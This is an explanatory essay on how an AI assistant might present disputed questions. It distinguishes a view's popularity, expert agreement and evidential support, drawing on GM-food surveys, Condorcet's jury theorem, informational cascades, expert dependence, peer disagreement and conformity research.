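# Should AI report how common a view is, or only whether it is well supported?

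## Popularity, expert agreement and evidential support

When people disagree about the answer to a question, an AI assistant such as ChatGPT can report how many people hold each view, how far experts agree, and how strongly the evidence favours each view. These measures often differ, but a reader who learns that most people hold a view can easily conclude that the evidence favours it.

The safety of genetically modified (GM) food is a convenient example because researchers have studied public opinion, expert agreement and the evidence on the same question. GM food contains an ingredient from a plant whose genes have been altered, usually so that the crop survives a weedkiller or poisons the insects that eat it. The Pew Research Center (2015), an American polling organisation, ran two surveys in 2014 with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large general science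 society. Among US adults, 37% said GM food is generally safe to eat and 57% said it is unsafe. Among AAAS scientists, 88% said it is safe. The Pew Research Center compared the two groups on 13 issues and found no wider gap on any of them.

The newest figures for the public come from Purdue University, which surveys more than 1,200 American adults each month on whether they agree that GM food "is safe to eat". *Consumer Food Insights* (Balagtas, Hubbell and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33% of retired people and 39% of everyone else agreed in February 2026. Retired people made up 31% of the sample, so the overall share was about 37%, the same as in 2014. The match is partly luck, because Purdue recruits from an opt-in online panel and counts people who somewhat or strongly agree, whereas the 2014 survey offered a choice between safe and unsafe. A month earlier, Purdue University (2026) got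 31% and 40% from two groups divided by body weight.

The main review of the evidence is the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). The Academies are nonprofit bodies that advise the United States on science, and their committee examined almost 900 publications on GM maize, soybean and cotton. It found "no substantiated evidence of a difference in risks to human health" between the GM crops then on the market and conventional ones. The committee cautioned that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect, and that long-term studies of human populations had not directly addressed GM food. It also declined to generalise about the benefits and risks of genetic engineering as such, because only two traits had reached wide commercial use.

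Two later reviews are consistent with this picture but don't resolve its limits. In *Comprehensive risk assessment revealed some physiological indicators responding to various GM-crop consumption*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) pooled 58 feeding studies, nearly all on rats, and found differences between animals on GM and non-GM diets in a few of 25 bodily measures. Livers were slightly heavier, relative to body weight, in animals that ate GM maize (a standardised difference of 0.11), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the team removed two of the studies. They found no reports of diseased organs, though they still want more research on metabolic effects. Most of the studies came from four institutions, one of them Monsanto, which sold GM seed.

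In *Genetically modified foods and human health*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent causal link between GM food and cancer, allergy or other chronic disease in people. The few studies with a possible signal mostly measured weedkiller use on GM crops rather than what people had eaten. The researchers also compared the year regulators approved GM food for sale in 27 countries with the years in which cancer trends changed there, and found no consistent pattern. This is a crude test, since the year of approval is a poor guide to how much GM food people ate.

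An assistant could truthfully answer that a little over a third of Americans think GM food is safe, or that nearly nine in ten AAAS scientists do. It could also answer that there is good evidence that the GM foods now on sale are no riskier than their conventional counterparts, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that they have no long-term effects at all.

### Three quantities

The prevalence of a view is the share of a named group, called the reference group, that accepts it when asked a particular question on a particular date. When the reference group is the general public, prevalence is also called popularity. Pollsters estimate prevalence from a sample of the group.

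Expert agreement is the share of people with relevant, tested competence who hold a view. It is calculated in the same way as prevalence but counts only those people, and "relevant" and "tested" are demanding conditions. GMWatch's *GMO Free USA questions the findings of a survey* (2015) raises the objection that nobody tested what the AAAS scientists knew about GM food. GMWatch campaigns against GM crops, but the objection is fair. The AAAS has members in every science, including astronomers and engineers, so the 88% figure is the prevalence of a view in a scientific society and only approximates expert agreement. The Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* gives a figure of 92% for a narrower group, working biomedical scientists with doctorates. Nobody tested them either, but it is mildly reassuring that the share is higher among scientists whose field is closer to the question.

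It does not always work out so neatly. In the same 2014 survey 31% of AAAS scientists favoured more fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. Among engineers the share was 53%, among earth scientists 42%, and among those in biology and medicine 25%. Whoever decides which field is the relevant one here also decides whether "the experts" are for or against. (Whether to have more fracking is partly a question of what one values, too, so none of these figures measures agreement about a fact.)

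Evidential support is how strongly the available evidence and arguments favour a claim, regardless of who believes it. The rats' liver weights, for example, don't depend on what anyone thinks about GM maize. Support comes in degrees and changes as evidence arrives. It has no agreed unit, which is one reason people cite the percentage of people who believe a claim instead. It also depends on a claim's exact wording, and "GM food is safe" is looser than anything the Academies' committee concluded.

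Any of the three can be high while another is low:

- GM food has low popularity, with high agreement among scientists and good evidential support.
- In 2014, 69% of US adults thought it unsafe to eat food grown with pesticides, and 31% of AAAS scientists did. Here the view is popular and the scientists mostly reject it.
- For much of the twentieth century most specialists blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found a bacterium in the stomachs of ulcer patients, and for some years the evidence for an infection ran well ahead of expert agreement about it.
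- A theorem with a freshly checked proof has about as much support as a claim can have, and almost nobody believes it, because almost nobody has heard of it.

In February 2026, 24% of retired respondents to the Purdue survey and 31% of the others agreed that food with deoxyribonucleic acid is unsafe to eat. Deoxyribonucleic acid is DNA, which is in nearly everything people eat, and presumably many respondents did not recognise the name. The claim has no evidential support, yet the share of people who agree with it is within about ten points of the share who think GM food is safe.

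Public beliefs about expert agreement are distinct from the agreement itself. In 2016 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how many scientists think genetically modified food is safe to eat. Only 14% said almost all of them, and 53% said half or fewer.

### Reference group, wording and date

A prevalence figure such as "37% think it is safe" cannot be interpreted without knowing who answered, what the question was, and when it was asked. Three other surveys included related questions about GM food. The Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) covers 20 places. The Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020) reprints Pew results from October 2019. Phillips (2025), in *As Harvest Season Meets Holiday Tables*, reports a survey by the International Food Information Council, an American organisation.

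| When | Who | What the pollsters asked | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | US adults | Is GM food generally safe or unsafe to eat? | 37% safe, 57% unsafe | Pew Research Center |
| 2016 | US adults | Is GM food better or worse for health than other food, or neither? | 39% worse, 48% neither, 10% better | Pew Research Center |
| October 2019 | US adults | The same comparison | 51% worse, 41% neutral, 7% better | Genetic Literacy Project |
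| 2019–20 | Adults in 20 places (median) | Safe, unsafe, or don't know enough? | 13% safe, 48% unsafe, 37% don't know enough | Pew Research Center |
| March 2025 | US adults aged 18 to 80 | Is your impression of biotechnology in food production favourable? | 20% favourable, 37% unfavourable | Phillips |
| February 2026 | US adults in an online panel | Do you agree that GM food is safe to eat? | 33% of retired people and 39% of others agree | Balagtas and colleagues |

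Much of the variation comes from the wording. When people can answer that they do not know enough, more than a third do, and the "safe" share falls to 13%, though the change of countries must account for part of that drop. In 2016 the pollsters allowed people to say that they were unsure, and 26% did. When the pollsters then asked the unsure which way they leaned, 58% of them chose the neutral answer. The same person can therefore count as undecided or as seeing no difference, depending on whether the interviewer asks a second time. The 2025 question is about a different subject, since a person can think GM food is safe and still dislike the industry behind it.

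The date also matters, because "worse for health" went from a minority answer in 2016 to a majority answer in 2019 on the comparison with other food. The shift came in the two years or so after the Academies published their review.

How common a view is also depends on which group is counted, and someone who wants to write "most people think" can usually find a group for which it is true. In the 2014 sample, 47% of men and 28% of women called GM food safe, and graduates were almost evenly divided. The Pew Research Center also fitted a statistical model to the answers to estimate the combined effect of schooling and scientific knowledge. The model gave a probability of 0.30 of calling GM food safe for a person with a high-school education or less and little science knowledge, and 0.65 for a person with a postgraduate degree and more science knowledge. These are predictions, not counts of people,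 but they suggest that the same view can be held by a minority in one group and a majority in another within a single country. Views also differ between countries. In the 2019–20 survey, 70% of Russians called GM food unsafe, while 31% of Australians called it safe and 31% unsafe.

### Three uses of a prevalence figure

There are three ways a writer or an AI assistant can use a figure for how common a view is, and people who argue about "reporting popular opinion" often have different uses in mind.

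One way to use a popularity figure is to report it. "In 2014, 57% of US adults told pollsters that GM food is generally unsafe" is a claim about adults, and its truth doesn't depend on whether GM food is safe. A grocer deciding what to stock may need this information. Some readers will move towards a view merely because they learn that many others hold it (the bandwagon effect), but reporting the figure doesn't assert that the view is correct.

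An AI can also convey how common a view is by giving each view space in proportion to its prevalence. The reader may never see a number, only that one side gets four paragraphs and the other gets one, and can't tell whose opinions set the proportion. If the writer goes by the public in 2014, more than half of an answer about GM food should explain why it is dangerous. If the writer goes by the AAAS scientists, about an eighth should at most. A writer who goes by evidential support would divide the space differently again, perhaps giving some to the difficulty of detecting long-term effects, which neither group was asked about. Journalists have long faced the problem of how to divide space, and they call one way of getting it wrong "false balance". OpenAI's rules for its assistants also cover how to allocate attention among views.

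The last is to offer prevalence as a reason to believe a claim, as in "most people think GM food is unsafe, so it probably is." Logicians call this an appeal to popularity, or *argumentum ad populum*, and class it as a fallacy. It concludes that a claim is true because most members of a group believe it. This leaves out the premise that members of the group tend to be right about such matters, and the argument is only as strong as that premise.

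The GM figures illustrate the gap. Taken at face value, the argument proves that GM food is unsafe if G is the American public and safe if G is the membership of the AAAS. It also proves that GM food was no worse for health than other food in 2016 but had become worse by 2019, because majority opinion in America had changed.

Inferences from numbers are still sometimes good, because the members of a group are well placed to know and the missing premise is true. For some questions, such as what a word means or which candidate is ahead, the headcount is the answer. Other questions mix facts with values. The Academies' committee did not think that health grounds justified compulsory labels on GM food, but it added that labelling also involves social and economic choices that a technical assessment cannot settle. What the public wants is relevant to those choices, but not to how GM maize affects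 the liver.

A statement about how common a view is can also suggest that the view is well supported. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether GM food is safe, and it replies that most people think it isn't. The reply literally reports only public opinion, but the person asked about the food and will naturally assume that the reply is meant to help answer that question. If the assistant leaves out public opinion, however, someone who wants to know where the public stands, or whether their own view is unusual, won't find out.

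More than a billion people now use AI systems, and a handful of companies decide how the assistants that most of these people consult report views and the evidence for them. A newspaper's choices about this affect its own readers, who can switch to another paper. If the assistants tend to present a view's popularity as evidence for it, a great many people will make the same mistake about the same questions. If they report only how well supported each view is, a few companies' judgement of the evidence will replace everyone else's, and users may lose sight of what their neighbours think. When someone asks a disputed question, should an assistant report how common each view is, or only how well supported it is? If it reports both, how can it keep users from confusing the two?

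## When the number of people who agree is evidence

An appeal to popularity leaves out the premise that the people who agree tend to be right about such matters. Probability theory offers a way to put a number on that premise. Agreement supports a claim only so far as it is likelier if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and under Bayes's theorem someone who learns of the agreement should multiply the odds by it:

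new odds = old odds × (probability of the agreement if the claim is true ÷ probability of the agreement if the claim is false)

Suppose a walker finds a mushroom and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is poisonous, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that most people in the nearest village call it poisonous. The villagers are cautious, so a majority would say this in 90% of cases where such a mushroom is poisonous, but also in 30% of cases where it is harmless. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises her odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. But if the villagers call every wild mushroom poisonous, she would hear the same answer either way, so the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 20%, however large the village is.

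The Americans who told Purdue's pollsters that food containing deoxyribonucleic acid (DNA) is unsafe were probably reacting to the long word. Like the villagers who distrust every mushroom, they would probably have objected in about the same numbers whether or not the substance was harmful, so how many objected is no evidence about DNA's safety.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The likelihood ratio can grow very quickly as more people agree. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that each juror has the same probability of choosing the correct answer, and that this probability is above one half. He also assumed that the jurors' errors are independent, so learning that one juror is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. Condorcet proved that under these conditions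 a larger jury is more likely to reach the correct verdict by majority, and that its probability of doing so approaches 100% as the jury grows.

The arithmetic is the same as for tosses of a biased coin. The probability that exactly k of n jurors are right is C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors out of n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the probability that the majority is right.

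| Each juror is right | Majority of 11 jurors is right | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% | almost never |
| 51% of the time | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% | almost always |

The top row shows the reverse of the theorem. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) states both results. When p is below one half, each added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right. People can easily do worse than chance on a question with a tempting wrong answer, and then a large majority is a reason to believe the opposite.

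The percentage in favour is also less informative than it looks. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2002) shows that in Condorcet's model, where each juror is right with probability p, the likelihood ratio is (p/(1 − p))^m. Here m is the margin, the number of votes for a verdict minus the number against. A 12 to 0 vote has a margin of 12 and a 507 to 493 vote has a margin of 14, so the close vote is stronger evidence. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the likelihood ratios are about 130 and 290.

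Readers are right to be suspicious of this result. If 1,000 jurors were each right 60% of the time, about 600 of them would choose the correct answer, and a vote as close as 507 to 493 would practically never happen. Anyone who sees such a vote should conclude that the jurors are less competent or less independent than the model assumes. List also shows that the margin is no longer enough on its own if jurors are better at recognising guilt than innocence, or vice versa.

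The margin needed depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with and how reliable the jurors are. List calculates that raising a claim's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 99% takes a margin of 288 votes if each juror is right 51% of the time, 29 votes if each is right 60% of the time, and 6 votes if each is right 90% of the time.

Condorcet's theorem can support contradictory conclusions if its conditions aren't checked. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of US adults called GM food unsafe and 37% called it safe. If 1,000 adults answered in those proportions, independently and each with a 60% chance of being right, the margin of 200 would give a likelihood ratio 36 digits long and make it practically certain that GM food is unsafe. On the same assumptions, the answers of 1,000 AAAS members would make it practically certain that GM food is safe. At least one of the two groups must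 therefore fail Condorcet's conditions.

One reason to side with the scientists is that they are probably more competent on this question. Grofman and colleagues explain that when independent voters differ in competence, the best rule is to weight each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A person who is right 90% of the time counts for as much as 5.4 people who are right 60% of the time, and a person who is right half the time gets no weight. In their example, two members of a group are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right about 87% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. If those two get one vote each and the other three split one vote equally, the group is right 93% of the time. This is the mathematical case for reporting expert agreement separately from popularity,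 although nobody has measured p for gastroenterologists or AAAS members.

### Errors in common

Real groups rarely meet the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people's errors can be related even if they have never talked to each other, because they may have read the same newspaper, learned from the same textbook or heard the same lying witness. If one of them is wrong, their shared source is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

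Statisticians have a simple formula for how much this matters. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if people always err together. The average of n people's estimates is then only as precise as the average from n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, which is not high, 1,000 people count for about ten. The first ten of them already count for about five, and a million would still count for just under ten, because the formula never exceeds 1/r. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes an analysis by Clemen and Winkler (1985) that measures panels of experts by their equivalent number of independent experts, and concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile because each extra one adds so little. (Several AI models trained on similar text can share errors too, so their agreement deserves the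 same discount.)

The formula is for averages of numerical estimates and is only a rough guide to votes on a yes-or-no question. For votes, Grofman and colleagues give an example with an opinion leader. Everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when thinking alone, but each voter copies the leader 20% of the time. If the leader is wrong, a fifth of the voters copy the error and 60% of the rest get the answer right, which is 48% of all voters. The majority in a very large electorate is therefore wrong whenever the leader is, so it is right 60% of the time, no better than one person. If voters copied the leader only 10% of the time, 54% of them would still be right when the leader was wrong, and the majority in a large electorate would almost always be right. A small change in how often people copy can therefore greatly change how strong the evidence from their agreement is.

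Shared evidence limits a group's reliability in a similar way, even if nobody copies anybody. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann replaced Condorcet's assumption about competence with a weaker one. They assumed that people do better than chance when their evidence is helpful and worse when it is misleading, and that it is helpful more often. Larger groups are still more reliable under this assumption, but only up to a limit. If the shared evidence is misleading in one case out of five and helpful in the rest, even an enormous majority will be wrong about that often.

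### Informational cascades

People can also come to agree by watching each other, even when everyone reasons well. Economists published two models of this in 1992. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint that may be wrong, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first.

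That person goes to A. The second person can work out that the first person's hint favoured A. Her own hint favours B, so the two cancel out, and she chooses A based on what everyone knew beforehand. She would also have chosen A if her hint had favoured A, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. He chooses A as well, and so does everyone after him. A passer-by sees 100 people in restaurant A, although 99 of them had hints favouring B.

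*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives a model for calculating how often this goes wrong. An informational cascade begins when a person who has seen what others did should copy them regardless of his or her own information. Suppose that options A and B start out equally likely to be better, that each private hint is right two times in three, and that anyone who finds them equally good tosses a coin.

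1. The first person follows her hint, so her choice reveals it.
2. The second person makes the same choice if his hint agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two people chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh, as if she were the first.
4. If both chose A, the third person chooses A even if her own hint favours B. The first choice doubled the odds in favour of A. The second multiplied them only by 1.25, because it might have been a coin toss. Together they make the odds 2.5 to 1, and a contrary hint halves that to 1.25 to 1, which still favours A.
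5. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A in any case, so the odds are still 2.5 to 1 for him. From here on everyone chooses A and nobody's choice reveals anything.

The first two people start a correct cascade with probability 2/3 × 5/6, or 5/9. They start a wrong one with probability 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9, and in the remaining 2/9 of cases the process starts again with the next pair. The eventual cascade is therefore correct with probability (5/9)/(7/9), which is 5/7, or about 71%, compared with 67% for one person with one hint. If 101 people with equally good hints had voted without seeing each other's choices, their majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

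Cascades form quickly, since the chance that none has begun after ten people is about 1 in 1,800. They also break easily, which Bikhchandani and colleagues use to explain why fashions can suddenly collapse. Suppose a thousand people have chosen A when a newspaper publishes a single new hint in favour of B, no more reliable than the private ones. The odds for A fall from 2.5 to 1.25, and the next person whose private hint favours B will choose B. The thousand earlier choices provide almost no evidence for A because nearly all were copies.

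Someone who sees only the final head count cannot tell a cascade from a thousand separate judgements. The likelihood ratio is 2.5 in the cascade, but it would be extremely large in the vote with hidden choices. To judge how strongly the count supports the view, a reader has to know how people arrived at it.

### Whether followers add anything

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman examines the same problem by asking whether it should help a layperson choosing between two experts to learn that many other experts agree with one of them. His main example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru accepts a claim, each follower will accept it too, whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio for a follower's opinion, given the guru's, is therefore 1, which means that the followers' agreement adds no evidence beyond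 the guru's own opinion, however many followers there are.

Even if a follower agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, his agreement adds no evidence so long as he is as likely to go along with the guru's false beliefs as with the true ones. A second person's agreement counts only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. She might be if she ran her own experiment, or if she listened to the first expert's reasons and looked for flaws he had missed, since she would then have some chance of catching a mistake.

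Goldman thinks scientists often criticise one another enough to be partly independent, so near-unanimity among them can be good evidence. He is much more doubtful about relying on numbers when experts are more evenly divided, because a smaller group can provide stronger evidence if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not tell a novice to believe the creationists. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that we treat experts as independent until we have a reason not to. Goldman rejected this default because people in the same field so often take their views from a common third party.

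In *When experts disagree* (2006), Coady replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even a follower who copies everything has usually chosen whom to copy, and may be good at choosing. If many sensible people with a choice of gurus chose the same one, that is some evidence in the guru's favour. The same goes for rumours, because people who hear a rumour can decline to believe it or to pass it on.

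Jennifer Lackey (2013) argues that people who rely on a common source can still check what they hear against what else they know, which gives their acceptance some value of its own as evidence. If they can't filter out errors in this way, then in her view they should not have counted as experts, and the problem is their incompetence rather than their reliance on a common source.

Coady and Lackey are right that relying on someone else's opinion doesn't automatically make one's own worthless, but Goldman's condition already allows for this. A follower who sometimes rejects the guru's errors is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. The remaining dispute is over how much such people add, and Zach Barnett (2019) gives the most usable answer. He proposes asking how confidently one could have predicted the agreement. If it was certain that twenty people would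 agree with each other, whatever they concluded, their shared belief is worth only as much as one person's, but it is worth more if they might well have disagreed. A layperson who cannot judge the science can often judge how predictable the agreement was. For example, they would expect a company's scientists to think its product is safe, but would be surprised if its competitors' scientists thought so too.

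### When consensus reflects knowledge

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, approaches the problem through explanation. Researchers can reach agreement because they know something, but also because they share a bias or are fighting a common foe. Boaz Miller argues that a consensus is likely to reflect knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it, and he gives three conditions under which this is so:

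- *Social calibration.* The researchers use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, so that they are really agreeing about the same claim.
- *Apparent consilience of evidence.* Several different lines of evidence seem to support the claim, so that the agreement does not hang on one method that might be faulty.
- *Social diversity.* The people who agree differ in background, interests and employer, which makes a shared bias a poorer explanation.

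The conditions for consilience and diversity serve much the same purpose as independence in Condorcet's theorem, and they are easier to check than a correlation coefficient. A report that 97% of climate scientists agree about the cause of global warming doesn't show whether either condition is met. Social calibration works against independence to some extent, because people who share standards of evidence can also share the errors built into those standards. When a consensus meets Miller's conditions, knowledge becomes a better explanation for it, but the consensus could still be mistaken.

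The oldest and largest appeal to agreement is the common consent argument, or *consensus gentium*, which infers that God exists from how many people have believed it. In *The Consensus Gentium Argument*, Meierding traces it back to Cicero, applies Bayes's theorem to it, and argues that it is a valid inductive argument that better worldwide polling will probably show to be sound as well. Better polling would show how many people believe in God, but the argument's weak point is its estimate of how many would believe if God did not exist. Those who think human psychology would produce widespread religious belief whether or not God exists will put the likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes the agreement very weak evidence.

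In *Consensus Gentium* (2011), Thomas Kelly also treats common consent as an argument to assess, not simply as a fallacy. He thinks its strength depends largely on how independently people formed their beliefs. Most people grow up with their parents' religion, so a few billion believers represent far fewer separate judgements. Converting to a religion, or staying in one after serious doubt, adds some independence, but a poll would not distinguish either from habit.

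Asking a crowd a second question can sometimes yield more information. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer it, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this can guess that many others will get it wrong.

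Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that 65% of people answer yes and predict that 80% will do the same, while 35% answer no and predict that 70% will answer yes. On average, people predict that 23.5% will answer no. The actual share is 35%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct even though it lost the vote. MIT reports that in tests on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' skin diagnoses and artwork prices, choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

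The predictions show roughly how people who lack the crucial information would answer, and the method counts only the support an answer gets beyond that. Prelec told Scientific American in *Hive Mind* that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. The method has trouble with a small group that is confidently wrong. People who think the Moon landings were faked know that most others disagree, and if the majority underestimates how many such people there are, "faked" will be surprisingly popular.

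### Counting heads after reading the evidence

The points above apply to people who know what others believe and little else. Often a person or an AI system can also look at the evidence directly, and there is a respectable argument that the number of people who agree then becomes irrelevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates this with a sprinkler that sometimes runs at night and makes the pavement slippery. Knowing that it is night helps you guess whether the pavement is slippery. But once you know that the sprinkler is on, the probability that the pavement is slippery is 90% whatever the time of day, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler screens off the night.

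On this view, expert opinion is connected to the truth only through the evidence and arguments that persuaded the experts. Someone who has that evidence and those arguments can assess them directly, and also counting the experts they persuaded would count the same evidence twice. Yudkowsky adds that in practice nobody can do without authority completely, because experts are more likely to know of counter-evidence that a layperson has never heard of. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defends a related position about disagreement between peers, people who are equally well informed and equally able. He argues that once he has thoroughly scrutinised the evidence, a peer's disagreement does not in itself make his belief less reasonable.

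The opposing view is that other people's judgements remain evidence about whether you have made a mistake. Suppose you add up a column of figures and get 431, while four colleagues, working separately, each get 441. Even though they have the same figures as you and no other evidence about the total, it would be foolish to insist on 431. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own, because otherwise you could conclude that you are the better judge merely by counting every disagreement as the peer's mistake.

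The two views conflict less than they seem to. Opinions may add nothing once the evidence is known, but people have only their own reading of the evidence, which can be wrong. Suppose a reader is right 80% of the time about whether a body of evidence favours a claim. She concludes that it does, with odds of 4 to 1. Then she learns that three independent experts, each also right 80% of the time, have read the same evidence and concluded that it doesn't. The odds fall to 1 to 16, so she should now give her first reading only a 6% chance of being right. If she had instead checked a proof by computer, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, she would still be more than 99% confident after hearing from the same three experts. How much the number of people who agree should count therefore depends on how reliable one's own assessment is compared with theirs, and on how independent they are.

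Kelly (2010) accepts that other people's opinions are part of the total evidence but rejects giving them equal weight, because two people who both misread the evidence do not become reasonable by adopting a view halfway between theirs. The number of people who agree would be enough on its own under the principle that, once you know what judgement a rational person has made from some evidence, the evidence itself adds nothing. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) finds this principle behind many views in the theory of knowledge and argues that it is false. One practical difficulty is that a verdict alone doesn't show how it should change when new evidence arrives.

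### Stomach ulcers

Specialists' long rejection of a bacterial cause for stomach ulcers is a good test of both views, but the case is famous because most specialists were wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens. In 1980 a reader without medical training had little evidence except the specialists' agreement that stress and acid caused ulcers, and it was reasonable to accept that view. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Doctors had learned from the same textbooks that bacteria could not live in stomach acid. In 1954 an American specialist, Eddy Palmer, searched more than a thousand stomach biopsies for bacteria and found none, probably because his stain didn't show them, and others relied on his result. Drugs that reduce acid healed ulcers, which fitted the accepted theory, although the ulcers usually came back. Specialists would quite likely have agreed on stress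 and acid even if bacteria caused ulcers, so the likelihood ratio for their agreement was not far above 1.

In 1984 Marshall and Warren reported in *The Lancet* that they had examined 100 patients and found the bacterium in nearly all of those with ulcers. They also found it in many patients without ulcers, and it might have been settling in tissue that was already damaged. Marshall then drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer. A reader who went by the evidence alone at this point should have concluded that the theory was promising but unproved. The specialists' doubts were still useful to her, because she might not have thought of the damaged-tissue explanation herself.

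By 1988 the evidence was much stronger. Marshall and colleagues published a trial in which duodenal ulcers, which form just below the stomach, came back within a year in 21% of patients who had got rid of the infection and in 84% of those who still had it. Yet a panel of the US National Institutes of Health didn't recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients until 1994.

Someone who treated each specialist as an independent peer would have kept rejecting infection as the cause for most of those six years. Someone who could read the trial competently and relied on it alone would have been right. A reader less sure of her competence could have reached the same conclusion by asking when and how the specialists had formed their opinions. Many had settled on acid years before the trial, so their views were not evidence of how a well-informed person would read its results. She needed the opinions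 of specialists who had studied the trial and tried to find fault with it.

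## What happens when people learn what others think

Bayes's theorem shows how much a careful reasoner should change her mind when she learns that other people agree. Since the 1930s, psychologists have measured how much people actually change their minds. They distinguish two reasons, which Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named in 1955. Under informational influence, people move towards a majority because they think its members may know something they don't. Under normative influence, people move because they want to fit in.

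A walker who planned to eat a mushroom alone but throws it away because the villagers call it poisonous is responding to information. If she is dining with the villagers and throws it away only to avoid an argument, the influence is normative, and she may still privately think the mushroom is safe.

Someone who asks an AI assistant a question is usually alone. If the reply mentions that most people think GM food is unsafe, nobody is watching to see whether the reader agrees. If her opinion shifts, it is probably because she has taken the majority view as evidence. Normative influence, the pressure to fit in, will still have some effect, since she may talk about food with friends later and not want to be the only one who disagrees. But experiments in which people answer privately are a better guide to the effect of an assistant's answer than experiments with an audience.

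### Conformity with and without an audience

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a student sat in a room with about seven others, and each said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Students who answered alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. But everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students in his 1955 report went along with them in 37% of those rounds, though about a quarter of the students never did.

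Much of this conformity was normative, meaning that people went along to fit in with the group. When Asch let students write their answers down instead of saying them aloud, errors fell by about two-thirds. Deutsch and Gerard had people sit in separate booths and answer anonymously by pressing a button. People in the booths conformed less than those who sat face to face, but they still conformed. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated Asch's experiment with 210 students in Bern in 2023 and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when the researchers paid students for correct answers.

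Rod Bond and Peter Smith (1996) combined 133 experiments of this kind from 17 countries. Conformity was higher when the majority was larger and in more collectivist countries, and it had declined in the United States since the 1950s. The Bern result is close to Asch's, so the decline may not be general.

Asch's participants could see the lines for themselves, but someone who asks whether GM food is safe can't check by looking. Other people's opinions should count for more when one's own evidence is weaker, so Asch's experiment may understate informational influence while overstating the effect of an audience.

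*CoBRA* (2025), which adapts classic bandwagon experiments to test AI agents, also uses a study of hotel towels. In the original American study, 44% of guests reused their towels when a card in the bathroom told them that most earlier guests had done so, compared with 35% of guests who saw an ordinary environmental message. Guests made this choice in private. A later study in German hotels didn't find the same advantage, so the evidence is weaker than the original study's fame suggests.

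### Songs, comments and guesses

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested, on a much larger scale, how people influence each other when nobody is watching them. In two experiments on the researchers' website, 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In each experiment, the researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds" of about 700 people, who also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

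The same songs did not succeed in all eight worlds, so popularity did not simply reflect quality. Salganik and colleagues judged quality by the choices of visitors who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which came 26th among visitors who saw no counts, first in one world and 40th in another.

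Two groups of 700 people will differ somewhat by chance. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly split the visitors who saw no download counts into random halves and compared each song's share of downloads in the two halves. The shares differed more between the groups that saw counts than between these halves, so the counts had made success less predictable. The counts had also made success more unequal.

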